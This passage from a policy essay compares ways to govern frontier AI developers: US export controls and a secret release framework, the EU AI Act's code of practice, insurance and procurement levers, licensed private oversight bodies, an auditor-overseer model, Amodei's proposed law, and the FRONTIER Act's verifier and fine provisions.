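The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major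 Questions Remain*.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only.

That framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, 28 organisations that usually disagree, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but warn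 that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to capture and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Secrecy would also be a problem inside a multistakeholder body, because civil society members would have to vote on a matching standard without knowing what the government looks for in a model, while corporate members might know.

### Europe's code of practice

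The EU has gone further in linking a voluntary text to a law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. These duties are broad, so the Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them.

Thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. About a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The experts missed the May deadline and finished in July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access to the experts through their own workshops. Companies did not control the text, but civil society had no vote on it, so this was a government-supervised expert process rather than a multistakeholder one.

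The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death linked to the model within ten.

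By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. This changes the decision about joining, because a company that stays out of an ordinary voluntary standard avoids the cost, while in Europe it still has to pay for compliance and also has to work out its own way to comply.

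The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. A fine of that size would deter the $500 million breach in the earlier example if the chance of punishment were more than one in three. But the Commission's powers are only four months old, and nobody yet knows how willing it is to use them against an American company.

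### Insurers and government buyers

AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. Insurers prefer to price a risk from past claims, and there are none for the worst AI accidents. A few start-ups now insure against narrower problems, such as an AI agent giving a customer false information, after checking the product against a standard.

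Even a willing insurer could cover only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose an accident would cost the world $5 trillion, and the developer's assets and insurance together come to $500 billion. The developer can lose no more than a tenth of the damage, so fear of lawsuits won't make it careful enough. A nuclear-style pool, in which every developer pays towards any developer's accident, would raise the amount available for compensation, but only a law could make all of them contribute. The pool would also give Google a financial interest in how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

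Governments can also use their purchasing to improve private standards, as Britain did for foreign forests without regulating them. In 2004, British government advisers accepted the FSC label as evidence that timber was sustainable, but accepted the PEFC label only as evidence that it was legal. PEFC changed its rules, and the next year the advisers accepted its label as evidence of sustainability too.

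An AI buyer could likewise insist on an audit of a certain assurance level. TechTarget suggests that the June order may not be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts. But a purchasing rule must specify something that can be checked. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the third-party audits and the condition on government purchasing in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law both depended on methods that did not yet exist. A consortium could help by developing these methods before a government requires their use.

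### Private bodies with a public licence

Legislators could reward companies for joining a private regime instead of punishing those that stay out. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government license several private bodies and let developers choose whether to submit to one's oversight. A developer that met the body's standard would be protected from tort lawsuits seeking compensation for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model.

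Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over such misuse. The shield is then worth $20 million a year, and the developer will join if oversight costs less than that. If courts decide that developers aren't responsible for what their customers do, the shield is worth nothing and no developer has a reason to join. The shield would also hurt victims, because they could sue only the person who misused the model, who may have no money.

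Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient body, as Gujarat's factories did with auditors. Ball acknowledges the risk of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it. The government could presumably revoke a lax body's licence, but it would have to notice the problem in time.

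A second model comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit overseer of auditors described earlier. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. The board re-examines a sample of audits, and found serious deficiencies in 46% of those it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It chooses riskier audits to review, so the average audit is probably better. Still, outsiders can get some idea from these figures of how often auditors fail, and nobody yet has comparable figures for audits of AI developers.

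An overseer of auditors also needs a standard for them to apply. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent board to write one for AI in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, and takes the international accounting standards as a model. Accounting bodies began writing those standards in 1973 and spent a quarter of a century running what Gadinis calls a club. The SEC refused to recognise the club's rules unless the club changed. In 2001 the club became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards.

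The third proposal, from Anthropic's chief executive, would compel developers by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers. It would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

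A compulsory wait keeps developers from losing ground to rivals that refuse to wait, which a voluntary body can't do. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic already hosts METR's evaluators, so the requirement to host evaluators would be easier for it to meet than for a competitor starting from nothing, but that advantage doesn't make the rule a bad one.

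### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place heavier duties on bigger developers. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

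| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

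Private standards would enter the law through the safety frameworks, which must incorporate widely accepted industry practices and methods. Each verifier would also propose tests when it applied for a licence, and these could be a consortium's. The Under Secretary would decide whether the tests were good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses several problems that made other audits unreliable. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to check the first, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Verifiers also have a strong reason to report problems, because they may lose their licence if a model they assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer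 ignored.

The bill also has weaknesses. The developer would still choose its verifier. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes the bill as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators, but the text only requires them to "retain" a verifier and give it timely access on request. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without that immunity, but it removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

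The standard verifiers apply is also loose. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh what remains. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a developer has done so, and a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a serious risk. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if better methods allowed developers to train dangerous models with less compute.

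Most fines are limited to $1 million per violation per day. With a 30% chance of punishment, deterring the $500 million breach would take a fine of about $1.7 billion, which a single violation would reach only after more than four and a half years. The Commerce Secretary has a stronger sanction, the power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking a suspension order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

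OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. The company would face the heaviest duties, but the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. An earlier, broader draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

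The bill is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. If it passed on the last day, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have another year after the first suitable verifier was licensed. Compulsory verification might not begin until the middle of 2028.

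| Proposal | Why developers would take part | Source of independence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's licensed private bodies | Protection from some lawsuits | Government licenses the bodies | Developers shop for a lenient body |
| Overseer of auditors | Investors, buyers or a law demand the audit | Full-time members with separate funding | Nobody demands the audit |
| Amodei's legislation | Compulsory | Outside testers, with government power to block training | Congress rejects it, or officials misuse the power |
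| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory for the largest developers | Licences, conflict-of-interest rules and repeat checks | Developers favour agreeable verifiers; loose pass mark |

### The case against government control

Much of the objection to government control concerns how this administration has used its power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The administration also restricted Anthropic by letter rather than through rulemaking, which is slow but lets people comment on a draft and challenge the final rule in court.

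Gadinis adds that a new agency would not be independent. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. A president could therefore tell an AI regulator to approve a friendly company's model or block a critic's. In September Trump wrote that "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" was the only guardrail AI needed.

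The same ruling affects the private models. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and appoints the overseer of auditors, so a president who controls the SEC can influence both. The accounting standards board is better protected because the public authorities that back it come from several countries and can veto only appointments.

Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, whoever was president. Stratfor's analysts warn that restrictions on release could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. These are reasons to limit a regulator's powers, but without a regulator, the members of a private body can ignore its standards.

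In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Heath, regarding the June order as a useful framework that should have been mandatory. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a law can make testing compulsory and also limit what officials may do with the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final suspension would need written reasons, expire after 90 days unless renewed, and be open to challenge in court. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still try to restrict one by giving a different reason.

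### Whether private standards delay law

Critics worry that companies use private bodies to persuade lawmakers to wait. Experimental evidence suggests that this can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

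A frontier AI consortium needs every leading developer to join if it is to prevent misuse, but full membership would also make its standard most effective at discouraging legislation, even if the standard were weak. The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether any law was delayed.

Private practice can also prepare the way for law. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Many had already done so voluntarily, so legislators could see from existing documents what was feasible. In the EU, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, modelled on European product-safety law, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. Gadinis's argument that the Act copied the companies' own system almost intact is therefore too strong, though it fits the later code of practice much better.

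The planned Standards Authority doesn't exist yet, so Congress may well have been slow in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any consortium. The Authority will be more likely to delay legislation once it has a board and certificates that its founders can show to legislators.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the problems testers find. Legislators could add such a duty to a private standard without rewriting it. They could also refuse to recognise the Authority's audits until its founders gave up control of the board, much as the SEC set conditions for the accounting club before relying on its standards.
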